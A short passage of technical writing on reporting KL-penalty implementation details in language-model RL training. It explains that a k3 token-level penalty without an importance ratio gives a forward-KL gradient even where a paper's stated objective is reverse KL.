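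A complete entry can be as short as "token-level k3 in the loss with no importance ratio, sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, one update per batch, β = 0.001, and a frozen reference." A reader can work out from this that the penalty's average gradient at each token was that of the forward KL, even if the paper's objective shows the reverse KL.
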